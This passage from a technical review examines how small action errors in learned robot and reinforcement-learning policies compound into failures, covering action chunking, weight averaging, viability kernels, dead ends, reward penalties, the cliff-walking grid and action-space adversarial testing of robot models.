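Better data can avoid the problem even there. Ordinary imitation works if the expert's feedback stabilises the system and the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions around its usual path. Once the training error is small enough, the execution error is at most the training error times a factor that grows only linearly in $H$. In the example, a few demonstrations with $x \ne 0$ would show whether the expert responds with $-1.2x$ or $0.95x$.

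These are worst-case results about specially built problems, and they don't show that a typical robot task behaves this way. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard stable system and measured how far each policy strayed in the direction where the expert stays at zero. As an ordinary network trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its deviation when it controlled the system rose. Taking no action or random actions led to larger deviations than the learned policies at first, but those deviations stopped growing and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy. Doing nothing would fail any task that requires movement, but the comparison with random actions shows that an error that depends on the state can be much more harmful than a larger one that doesn't.

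### Acting without looking

A policy can weaken a harmful feedback loop by executing actions in chunks, without using new observations until each chunk ends. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Control engineers usually advise against action chunking because the robot can't correct errors during a chunk.

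Suppose the true system is $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$, and the learned policy is $u = 0.2x$. With an observation at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1. Now let the policy predict a whole chunk, using a mistaken model in which the state shrinks to $0.7x$ after each of its actions. The predicted actions are $0.2x$, $0.14x$, $0.098x$ and so on. After a chunk of $\ell$ actions, the true deviation is

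$$\big(2\times 0.9^{\ell} - 0.7^{\ell}\big)\,x .$$

A chunk of length $\ell = 1$ multiplies the deviation by 1.1, as before. A chunk of length $\ell = 8$ multiplies it by 0.80, whereas eight single steps would multiply it by 2.1. The predicted actions decay toward zero, and the system's own stability then shrinks the deviation. In this example, chunks of six or more steps are long enough for this to happen.

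The general theorem has the same form. It requires the learned policy to be stable in the model that its predictions imply, though this model needn't resemble the real system. If the policy is stable in this sense and the chunks are longer than a threshold that grows only logarithmically with the stability constants, the execution error is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task is. The robot must execute the whole chunk, because predicting eight actions and executing only the first leaves the harmful feedback loop in place.

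Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated tool-hanging task, where executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions had much less effect. In such tasks, a low-level controller pulls the hand towards the policy's target positions, which makes the combined system that the policy commands stable. Goyal's measurements suggest that it is not completely stable. On HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely reduced performance.

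For systems that need quick correction, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. They still record the action the expert intended, so the data include the expert's recoveries from deviations. They prove that with a mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations, the error grows at most linearly with the length of the task. On HalfCheetah, this worked even with perturbations of about 0.4 on an action range of −1 to 1. Training on the noisy actions instead failed catastrophically at that noise level.

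### How long to commit

A robot can safely act without looking during some phases of a real task but not others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the effect on a real robot arm. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a chunk of movements. Theirs predicted 20 actions at a time, at 30 per second.

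| Actions executed before looking again | Flip a mug | Place tape | Hang a mug | Stack cubes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 100% | 35% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| 15 | 95% | 100% | 35% | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| 20 | 90% | 95% | 35% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Adaptive, 13.5 on average | 95% | 100% | 60% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

Replanning too often was worse than replanning too rarely. This fits the theory, although frequent replanning can also hurt in other ways, such as by making the robot switch between two workable plans. In the adaptive method, the model generates eight candidate chunks of actions, picks a representative one, and recomputes its actions with some of the other chunks held fixed. The robot executes the chunk up to the first action that the model fails to reproduce. The robot therefore executed long chunks in free space and shorter ones when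 grasping or placing an object.

The gain was largest for hanging a mug, which requires alignment to within a centimetre. With 20 trials per setting, the gain was 12 successes instead of 7. For stacking cubes, the adaptive method did slightly worse than the best fixed length. The method also can't detect an error that the model makes consistently, because it checks the model only against itself.

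Errors within a chunk can also be consistent because of how the chunk is generated. Many of these models start from random numbers and gradually turn them into actions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, fed the same random numbers to three models in many scenes. A given set of numbers shifted the actions in much the same direction whatever the scene or instruction, and reversing the signs of the numbers tended to reverse the shift.

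The cause is the average of the random numbers over the chunk. The numbers are drawn with a mean of zero, but the average of ten typically differs from zero by about 0.3. Smooth movements have strongly correlated actions, so the model turns this average into an offset across the whole chunk. The directions of the average and the resulting push had a similarity of 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

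Errors that persist over several steps add up faster than independent ones. If an uncorrected error of 0.1 per step stays the same within each chunk of ten steps and changes at random between chunks, the typical displacement after 100 steps is about 3.2, compared with 1 for independent errors.

Lee and colleagues subtracted the average before generating the actions and trained the model to give similar actions for a set of random numbers and its negative. On a real robot arm, this raised the success rate from 40% to 68% over 50 trials in ten tasks, though hanging tasks did not improve. The original model often pressed down on objects until the robot stopped, which the corrected model never did.

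### Neighbouring checkpoints

Two nearly identical networks can behave very differently, even when trained on plentiful data. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. They made the task as easy as they could, with a deterministic expert, deterministic dynamics, 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and an imitator that could represent the expert's policy.

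The imitation loss, which measures the difference between the two policies' actions on held-out expert states, fell smoothly, but the return swung wildly, even from one weight update to the next. Block and colleagues then took a network with a good return and changed its weights in tiny steps along two directions that training might have taken. The loss changed almost linearly, while the return jumped erratically.

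Training updates a network using small random batches of data, so the weights always jitter a little. Block and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop between policy and environment amplifies this jitter. They tried 278 variations of the training. Other architectures, standard regularisation and an unlimited supply of new demonstrations didn't stop the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate did, but they slowed training.

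The best remedy was to average the weights over training:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1} .$$

Here $\theta$ is the latest set of weights, $\tilde\theta$ is their running average, and a small $\gamma$ gives older weights more influence on the average. The averaged network had much steadier returns in every setup, and averaging never lowered the return.

A simplified model in the same paper shows why averaging helps. In it, the policy has a single weight, the loss grows with the square of the weight's error, and the walker falls if the error exceeds 0.15. Errors of 0.14 and 0.16 therefore have similar losses, but only the larger one makes the walker fall. If jitter gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.1, the walker falls at about 13% of checkpoints. If averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, it falls at fewer than one in a million.

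Agents that learn from rewards have the same problem. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that popular algorithms for continuous control pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. Two policies with the same return can therefore differ in how often a small update ruins them. Rahn and colleagues also found simple paths out of these regions and developed a procedure that follows these paths to more robust policies.

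Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured the spread for PPO by updating a trained policy separately with many different batches and calculating the standard deviation of the resulting returns. They compared PPO with the method of Rahn and colleagues, which rejects updates that too often lead to very low returns, and with a method of their own, which steers training away from states where extreme returns are likely.

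| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Avoiding extreme returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

Both methods reduced the spread in three tasks but increased it on HalfCheetah, so neither works on every task. The training algorithm also affects robustness. Evolution strategies train a policy by trying random changes to its weights. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), policies trained this way tolerated weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on how failure was defined.

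### From weights to actions

A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the action in state $s$ by about

$$\Delta a(s) \approx \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta ,$$

so it is an action perturbation, but a special kind. Like a rounding error, it repeats in the same states, and it can weaken the policy's corrections. A policy that fails under such a change may still cope well with independent motor noise or a single push. The opposite is possible too. A weight change that affects only states the agent never visits costs nothing, but a push into those states may be fatal.

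The same weight change $\Delta\theta$ can also move the actions a lot in one network and hardly at all in another, so the spread of returns after an update doesn't measure how much return the agent loses per unit of action error. Block and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because their imitation loss is based on differences in actions. They show that small average differences on the expert's states can accompany large differences in return. But once the walker leaves those states, its actions may differ from the expert's by much more, and the loss doesn't include those differences.

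A more direct test would be to record the action differences during a failed run and add them to the original policy's actions in random order. If the walker then stayed upright, the size of the differences could not explain the fall, and the cause would have to be their timing and dependence on the state.

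## How hazards turn small deviations into catastrophes

When a walking robot falls, the fall usually becomes unavoidable some time before the robot hits the ground. The action that made it unavoidable may have looked harmless, because the robot was still upright afterward. Finding such actions requires knowing which states near a hazard still allow the robot to avoid it.

### The point of no return

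Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, build on viability theory, which studies when a system can stay out of its failure set, $S_F$, forever. Its central object is the viability kernel,

$$S_V = \{\, s : \text{some policy starting in } s \text{ keeps out of } S_F \text{ forever} \,\}.$$

A state outside the kernel is unviable. The agent may not have failed yet, but every sequence of actions from that state leads to failure in finite time. In a viable state, an action is viable if it leads to another viable state. If the action leads out of the kernel, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) calls the state and action a critical pair. In a deterministic system, an agent that starts inside the kernel can fail only by passing through a critical pair.

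Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian to show that a catastrophe can become unavoidable before it happens. The car can only accelerate or brake. Suppose it travels at $v = 20$ metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at $b = 8$ metres per second squared. It then needs $v^2/2b = 25$ metres and 2.5 seconds to stop. If the pedestrian is standing 24 metres ahead, the car hits them two seconds later at 4 metres per second, even if it brakes at once. At twice the speed, the car needs 100 metres to stop.

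Suppose a policy chooses an action every tenth of a second and starts braking exactly 25 metres from the pedestrian. If one wrong action delays braking by one step, the car has only 23 metres left and hits the pedestrian at 5.7 metres per second. If the brakes are instead 5% too weak, it hits them at 4.5 metres per second. A policy that starts braking at 30 metres stops in time in both cases.

The viability kernel assumes that the machine carries out actions exactly. With perturbations, the agent needs to stay in a smaller set, from which it can avoid failure despite any error within the limit. Massiani and colleagues call this set the invariance kernel or discriminating kernel. If the brakes may be up to 5% too weak, its boundary lies at 26.3 metres instead of 25.

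### Costly states, terminal states and dead ends

A penalty state takes away some reward but lets the agent carry on. A robot that steps in a puddle may lose 5 points and still reach its goal. A terminal state ends the episode, so the agent gets no later rewards. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes a dead end as a state from which the episode continues but the agent eventually reaches an undesired terminal state, whatever actions it chooses. The car 24 metres from the pedestrian is in a dead end for two seconds.

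Dead ends make learning difficult because the penalty arrives after a series of actions that made no difference. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) address this with a separate, undiscounted decision process that gives a reward of −1 for reaching a bad terminal state and 0 otherwise. Its optimal value, with the sign reversed, is the lowest probability of a bad outcome that any policy can achieve. The value is therefore exactly −1 in a dead end, however long failure takes. They also prove that a gap separates −1 from the values of all actions that do not make failure certain.

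They applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Among patients held out from training, it flagged 2.7% of those who died as being in a dead end as early as 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. This suggests the point of no return can come days before the visible failure. However, the records cannot show whether another treatment would have saved these patients. The method also flagged patients at an estimated value of −0.25, far from the −1 of a true dead end, so a flag indicates a high estimated risk rather than a certainty.

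### The jump at the boundary

Suppose leaving the kernel costs the agent an amount $L$ of return, and errors that stay inside it cost almost nothing. Then

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \Pr(\text{leaving the kernel}) \times L .$$

The size of the error affects only the probability. Let $m$ be the margin, the distance from the chosen action to the nearest critical one. If the motor adds an error drawn evenly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, the probability of crossing is $(\epsilon - m)/2\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is larger than $m$, and zero when it is smaller. With $L = 100$, the losses from one such action are:

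| Error limit $\epsilon$ | Expected loss, margin 0.02 | Worst-case loss, margin 0.02 | Expected loss, no margin | Worst-case loss, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

With a margin of 0.02, making the motor almost seven times as precise doesn't change the worst-case loss, but a further improvement eliminates it. Without a margin, greater precision doesn't help, because half of all errors go in the wrong direction, however small they are.

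Policies often leave little or no margin because the reward tends to increase towards the boundary. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave. Massiani et al. (2025) rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning at 40 degrees, further than its motor could hold it. All the trained policies leaned towards that angle, though those trained with a larger bonus for random behaviour stayed closer to upright.

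Whether the action value $Q$ really jumps depends on how quickly failure follows. In 2021, Massiani and colleagues derived a jump for systems in which failure follows within a fixed time of leaving the kernel. In many smooth systems there is no such limit, because an agent just outside the boundary can delay failure for a very long time. Take the unstable system

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 1,$$

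with failure at $|x| = 20$. At $x = 10$, full power ($u = -1$) just holds the system in place, so the kernel is the range from −10 to 10. If the motor delivers −0.99 once, the state moves to 10.01. From then on the excess over 10 grows by 10% per step even at full power, and the system fails after 73 steps. If the error is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it fails after 121 steps.

Without discounting, a failure penalty of 100 lowers the agent's return by 100 after either error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it lowers the return by 48 after the larger error and 30 after the smaller one. Discounting makes the value continuous at the boundary, but an error 100 times smaller still causes more than 60% as much loss. The loss grows like $\delta^{0.105}$, a kind of power law that chaotic dynamics can also produce.

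If the motor can add an error of up to 0.1 to any command, the safe range shrinks from ±10 to ±9. With an error of up to 1, it shrinks to the single point $x = 0$.

### How discounting and mild penalties hide the jump

The same delay can make a fatal action look attractive during training. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, failure follows at most $T$ steps after leaving the kernel, and the designer charges a one-off penalty $P$ for it. An agent that leaves the kernel could earn 1 per step until it fails, while an agent that stays inside might earn nothing. Leaving is therefore sure to be the worse choice only if

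$$\gamma^{T} P > \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is a condition that Thomas and colleagues proved, rewritten for a one-off penalty. For the car, $T$ is 25 steps of a tenth of a second:

| Discount $\gamma$ | Penalty that guarantees safety | Highest possible return without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 52 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 129 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1,319 | 5 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 100 is ten times the highest possible return, but discounted to the point of no return it is only 7.2, and the agent can earn up to 9.3 by driving on. The fatal action then has a positive advantage, so a test based on action values does not detect the critical states.

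The table gives the worst case, and a smaller penalty is enough if staying safe also earns a good reward. But the required penalty can grow exponentially with the delay. Massiani and colleagues worked out a case in which a robot loses reward while it drives along a shelf and gains reward while it falls. With their settings, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 295 if it takes five. Once the penalty is high enough, raising it further does not change the best policy or the values inside the kernel.

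Discounting also makes it harder for an agent to learn to tell dead ends from safe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assigns failure a cost of 1, discounted over time. Under the best policy, the discounted cost is 0 in a safe state and at least $\gamma^{T-1}$ in a dead end, where failure follows within $T$ steps. For $T = 25$, this lower limit is 0.79 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.08 with $\gamma = 0.9$, which a neural network could easily fail to distinguish from 0.

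### The cliff-walking grid

The small gridworld in Example 6.6 of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* shows how a hazard changes which route is best. The version in Gymnasium, a software library of test environments, is called *Cliff Walking* and has 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted. A fall therefore lowers the agent's total reward, but the agent can still reach the goal afterward.

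The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, in 13 steps. A route through the next row up takes 15 steps, and one through the top row takes 17. Suppose that at each step, with probability $p$, the agent moves in a random one of the four directions instead of the one it chose, and that it returns to its row after a deviation.

On the edge route, each of the ten cells beside the cliff then carries a probability of $p/4$ of a fall. A fall from the $c$-th of these cells loses $101 + c$, because the agent pays the penalty and has to repeat its earlier steps. Added over the ten cells, this gives $1{,}065 \times p/4 \approx 266p$. On every route, a random move to the right in the start cell also causes a fall, which adds $25p$. The remaining terms are wasted steps. To first order in $p$, the expected costs are

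$$\text{edge: } 13 + 304p, \qquad \text{middle: } 15 + 45.5p, \qquad \text{top: } 17 + 45.5p .$$

| Route | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.5\%$ | $p = 1\%$ | $p = 2\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 13 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| Middle | 15 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Top | 17 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |

The edge route becomes worse than the middle route at $p \approx 0.77\%$ and worse than the top route at $p \approx 1.55\%$. If an adversary chooses the replacement move, the first threshold drops to about 0.19%. The middle and top routes have the same first-order term, because a fall from the middle row takes two wrong moves in a row. By a rough estimate that includes such double errors, the top route becomes better than the middle one only at about 15%.

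Sutton and Barto use the grid to compare two learning algorithms. Both update their estimate of $Q(s,a)$ after each move, but towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ in Sarsa is the move the agent actually makes next. During training, both agents explore by making a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning assumes that the best move will follow, so the risk of a random step off the cliff never enters its values, and it learns the edge route. Sarsa includes that risk. It lowers the value of each cell beside the cliff by about 2.7 on average, more than the two extra steps of the middle route, and Sarsa learns a detour through the upper part of the grid.

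Q-learning therefore earns less during training, even though it learns the correct values for an agent that has stopped exploring. At $p = 10\%$, allowing for repeated falls, the edge route costs a little over 50 per episode and the other two a little over 20. If the exploration rate gradually drops to zero, both algorithms settle on the edge route, so Sarsa's caution disappears along with the noise that caused it. (Entropy regularisation, a training bonus for random behaviour, also moves the route away from the cliff, as Massiani and colleagues found.)

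The result is different if the noise comes from the motor, because it is then part of the environment's dynamics and Q-learning accounts for it too. EnvPool's *Toy Text* describes a slippery version of the grid in which a move goes in the intended direction or either of the two perpendicular ones, each with probability 1/3. A third of attempts to move along the edge then end in a fall, and Q-learning's value estimates reflect this.

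### Forgetting rare catastrophes

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard can forget how to avoid it because it now rarely encounters it. Lipton and colleagues built a simple test called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step is the player's height, which equals its position, and the player falls off beyond either end. A good policy climbs and then turns back shortly before the top edge.

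A DQN agent quickly learned such a policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. From the middle of the hill, always moving right earns about 37 points in 50 steps and then ends in a fall. A player who hovers at 0.9 earns as much in about 42 steps and can keep going.

The failure happens because DQN learns from a store of recent experience, and once the agent stops falling, falls make up a shrinking share of it. The network then generalises from the remaining data, in which moving right has always brought more reward. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because it has no effect once the store contains no falls. A table of values would keep the old value for the edge, so the failure comes from the function approximator. It is so harmful because the highest reward is right next to the edge.

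*Trial without Error* (2017) provides related evidence. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action. When the blocking stopped, the agent received penalties for catastrophes and learned to avoid most of them, but their rate levelled off above zero. In Pong, an agent still under supervision attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes, and these attempts became less frequent only when its learning rate was set to zero.

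Lipton and colleagues trained a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a given number of steps. The fear model has its own permanent store of dangerous states. DQN multiplies the fear model's prediction by a constant and subtracts the result from the learning target. In Adventure Seeker, agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Sampling past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not improve on ordinary DQN.

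In Cart-Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the results depended on how many steps of warning the fear model was meant to give. With five steps, some runs went well but others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole, so the agent could not learn anything useful from the penalty. Lipton and colleagues then used 20 steps. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

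### Termination and the humanoid

Simulators often end an episode as soon as a robot falls, to save computing time. In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects the return of a simulated humanoid. They changed a single network weight in a trained policy for a 1,000-step task by amounts between −1 and 1, and plotted the resulting loss. The curve was rugged and had jumps, and the gradient computed through all 1,000 steps had a magnitude above one million.

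Suppose a humanoid receives a reward of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, but the simulator ends the episode if the torso drops below 80 centimetres. If a slight change in one action lowers the torso at step 400 from 80.1 to 79.9 centimetres, the return drops from as much as 1,000 to 400. The humanoid might have recovered from the lower position, in which case the termination rule creates the hazard, rather than the physics.

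Chaotic dynamics also contribute to the rugged curve, and the plot does not separate the two causes. Unlike chaos in a smooth system, termination can make the return discontinuous even over a finite horizon. This matters for training because the gradient on either side of a jump contains no information about it. For a humanoid whose torso stays at 80.1 centimetres, the return may have zero gradient with respect to height even though the humanoid is 1 millimetre from losing 600 points.

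Xu and colleagues trained their policies over windows of 32 steps and used a learned value function to estimate the rewards after each window. This gave a much smoother curve and faster training, but it smooths only the estimate. The finished policy's return still has jumps, and a smooth value function tends to rate states just outside the boundary too high and states just inside it too low.

### Is a hazard only a badly chosen reward?

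A sceptic could argue that all these examples come from a poorly chosen reward. On this view, if falls matter, the designer should penalise them heavily enough, and an agent that maximises the corrected return will keep the right distance from the hazard by itself.

This is true of some of the failures. If a fall in the cliff grid ended the episode with a penalty of only 10, the best policy would be to jump off at the first step, because reaching the goal incurs a total penalty of 13. A larger penalty for falling corrects that. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems in which failure follows within a fixed time, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy safe. They also show that the size of the penalty needed depends heavily on the rest of the reward. In a simulated satellite task with a discount factor of 0.6, any positive penalty was enough when the only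 reward was for reaching a stable orbit. When the satellite was rewarded for being near the right distance regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be 111 times that reward.

But a safe policy in this sense can still have no margin for error. On the cliff grid without noise, an agent on the edge route never falls, so it never incurs the penalty. The route is two steps shorter than the next, so it remains optimal even if the penalty is raised from 100 to a million. If the trained policy runs on a machine with noise, a larger penalty makes the result worse. With a penalty of 1,000, the edge route becomes worse than the middle one at $p \approx 0.08\%$ instead of 0.77%. Correcting the reward does not fix this, because the error is in the dynamics the designer assumed during training.

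The kernel depends on the dynamics, the available actions and the failure set, but not on the reward. The car needs 25 metres to stop under any reward function.

A penalty also cannot reliably express a limit on the probability of failure. Designers need such a limit when noise is unbounded, because there may be no policy that rules out failure entirely. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one safe and one that earns a reward but leads to failure. The designer wants the agent to take the risky action at most 10% of the time. If the penalty for failure is below 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and if it is above 10, the best policy never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions earns the same return, so a policy that always fails scores as well as one that fails 10% of the time.

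## Measured effects of action perturbations on trained policies

Researchers measure the sensitivity of complex policies by running them, disturbing their actions and recording how much return they lose. They rely on experiments because nobody can calculate the viability kernel of a robot arm that works from camera images, or tabulate the action values of a policy with three billion parameters. The measured loss depends heavily on how they choose the disturbances.

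### Noise sweeps, single errors and adversaries

In a noise sweep, the tester adds random noise to every action and repeats the test at several noise levels. Plotting return against noise level shows how much noise the policy tolerates and whether its return drops gradually or suddenly. Sweeps easily miss rare failures. If noise makes a robot fall in 1% of episodes, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no falls.

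In a single-error test, the tester changes one action and then lets the policy choose the rest. Averaged over many runs, the change in return is the advantage of the changed action, so the test measures how well the agent recovers. It can't reveal failures that require two errors in a row, so some testers change the first few actions instead of one.

An adversarial test searches within a fixed limit for the perturbations that lower the return most. Only this kind of test estimates the worst-case return.

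The measured effect of a perturbation also depends on the score used. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) tested robot arms on tabletop tasks and found that perturbed inputs can change an arm's path substantially even when the arm still completes the task. A success rate doesn't distinguish an arm that narrowly misses a glass from one that stays well clear of it, if both complete the task.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

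*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) presented an early attack on actions. As Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) explain in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, the attack shifts each action, within a limit, in the direction that lowers the estimated value fastest. Its inventors called it "myopic" because that estimate assumes no further perturbations will follow.

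The agent in the earlier example walks along a ledge, one step from the edge, for 1,000 steps and falls only after two wrong moves in a row. A first wrong move does not reduce the return if the agent can correct it, so its estimated value is as high as that of a correct move. The myopic attack therefore cannot identify a harmful move, and the worst-case return appears to be 1,000. An adversary that plans ahead makes the agent fall on its second move, for a return of 1.

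The 2019 paper also considered limits on perturbations across time, as well as on the size of each one. These two kinds of limit can have very different effects. Suppose a robot falls if a single action is off by more than 0.3. An adversary that can add at most 0.1 at each of ten steps cannot cause a fall with a single action, but one with a total budget of 1 across the same ten steps can add 0.31 to one of them.

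Finding the strongest adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem, as it was in the gridworld with misreported positions. The fixed policy $\pi$ is again part of the environment, but the adversary's action is now a perturbation $\delta$, and the machine executes $\pi(s)+\delta$. For a deterministic policy, the worst-case value satisfies

$$\underline V(s) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[ R(s,\pi(s)+\delta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s)+\delta)\,\underline V(s') \Big].$$

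This is the usual equation for an optimal policy, with a minimum over perturbations in place of the maximum over actions. Nie and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the action-value version of such an equation to any starting guess converges to the worst-case values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes make it at least 100 times smaller.

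*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, covers the more general case of an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities in each state. The best such adversary needs neither memory nor randomness, so for action errors, one fixed perturbation per state is enough. If the adversary has a shared budget, the state must include the amount left.

### Adversaries that fail to learn

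A computer can solve this equation exactly only for small problems. For larger ones, Zhang and colleagues suggest representing the adversary as a neural network and training it with any standard algorithm. The trained adversary may be far from optimal. If it lowers the return to 600, the true worst-case return is 600 or less, so a weak adversary always makes the policy look more robust than it is.

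In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained policies to drive a simulated point robot or car to a goal. They then trained adversaries to perturb the policies' commands so that the vehicle would reach a different goal. Some adversaries observed the vehicle's state, the policy's command and the distance to the adversary's goal, while others observed only the command and the distance.

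The adversaries that observed more did worse. They steered the point robot to their goal an average of 6.2 times per episode, compared with 11.1 for the others, and the car 1.5 times, compared with 5.5. The best possible adversary could ignore any extra information, so the difference must come from training. For the point robot, only two of the five adversaries with full information learned to earn high rewards, while four of the other five did. Testing only with full-information adversaries would have made the point robot's policy seem about half as vulnerable as it was.

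A careful tester trains several adversaries with different starting points, inputs and algorithms, and reports the policy's lowest return against any of them. The tester also has to train new adversaries whenever the policy changes. An old adversary may fail against a retrained policy only because it learned to exploit the old policy's behaviour.

In 2020, Lee and colleagues also noted that when an adversary perturbs a policy's actions, the policy still sees the true state, so its next action tends to correct the error. Policies that often gave commands at the limits of the allowed range resisted perturbations better, probably because clipping cancels any perturbation that points beyond the limit. This protection comes from the machine's command limits rather than from a smoother network. The experiment measured how well an adversary could steer the vehicle, not how much a small error near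 a hazard reduces return.

### Robot models with noisy actions

The vision-language-action models that control robot arms are much larger than these policies. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They applied 17 kinds of disturbance across the actions, camera images, surroundings and instructions, and concluded that actions were the most fragile of the four.

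A model called π0 ("pi-zero") succeeded in 96.0% of episodes without noise. It succeeded in 52.4% with action noise of 0.05 on a range of −1 to 1 (2.5% of the range's width), and failed completely with noise of 0.1 (5%).

A noise sweep alone can't show which channel is the most fragile, because the answer depends on the units. With camera noise that had a standard deviation of 70 brightness levels out of 255, or 27%, the success rate was 51.4%, almost the same as with action noise of 2.5%. This doesn't mean the model is ten times as sensitive to action noise, because independent errors in thousands of pixels largely cancel, while errors in the handful of numbers in an action cancel far less.

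Constant errors did more harm than random ones. The success rate was 63.5% under uniform noise of up to 0.04, but only 23.0% under a constant offset of 0.03. In the usual LIBERO set-up, a full command moves the gripper by 5 centimetres, so the offset adds 1.5 millimetres per step, or 15 centimetres over 100 steps if nothing corrects it. Over the same 100 steps, the uniform noise typically displaces the gripper by only 1.2 centimetres.

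The reported noise sizes do not all fit on one scale. The success rate was 31.4% under Gaussian noise with a stated standard deviation of 0.3, although noise of 0.1 had reduced it to zero in the sweep. Comparisons between types of noise in this study are therefore uncertain.

Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to training on fixed demonstrations, which lets errors compound once the arm leaves familiar states. They cite Tessler and colleagues for the claim that reinforcement learning studies often use noise of 0.1 or more. In that work, however, 0.1 is the probability that an action is replaced or the weight of an adversary's action in a blend, not the size of an added error. The tasks also differ.

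The experiments compare networks on the same tasks, but do not vary the task's tolerance for error or the mechanics of the arm. Guo and colleagues retrained π0 to withstand disturbed inputs and worst-case action errors. Its average success rate rose from 62.6% to 90.0% under camera disturbances, but only from 44.5% to 53.3% under action disturbances. This is consistent with the network having caused most of the loss from camera noise, while the task and the arm cause much of the loss from action noise. The retraining may also have been better suited to camera disturbances.

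### Worn joints and heavy loads

A real arm's errors are rarely independent noise. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, built a benchmark called RoboStress that simulates the mechanical causes joint by joint:

- Friction is strongest near zero speed, so a small command may hardly move the joint.
- When a worn gear reverses direction, the motor first turns through a gap while the arm stays still. The error therefore depends on the joint's earlier motion.
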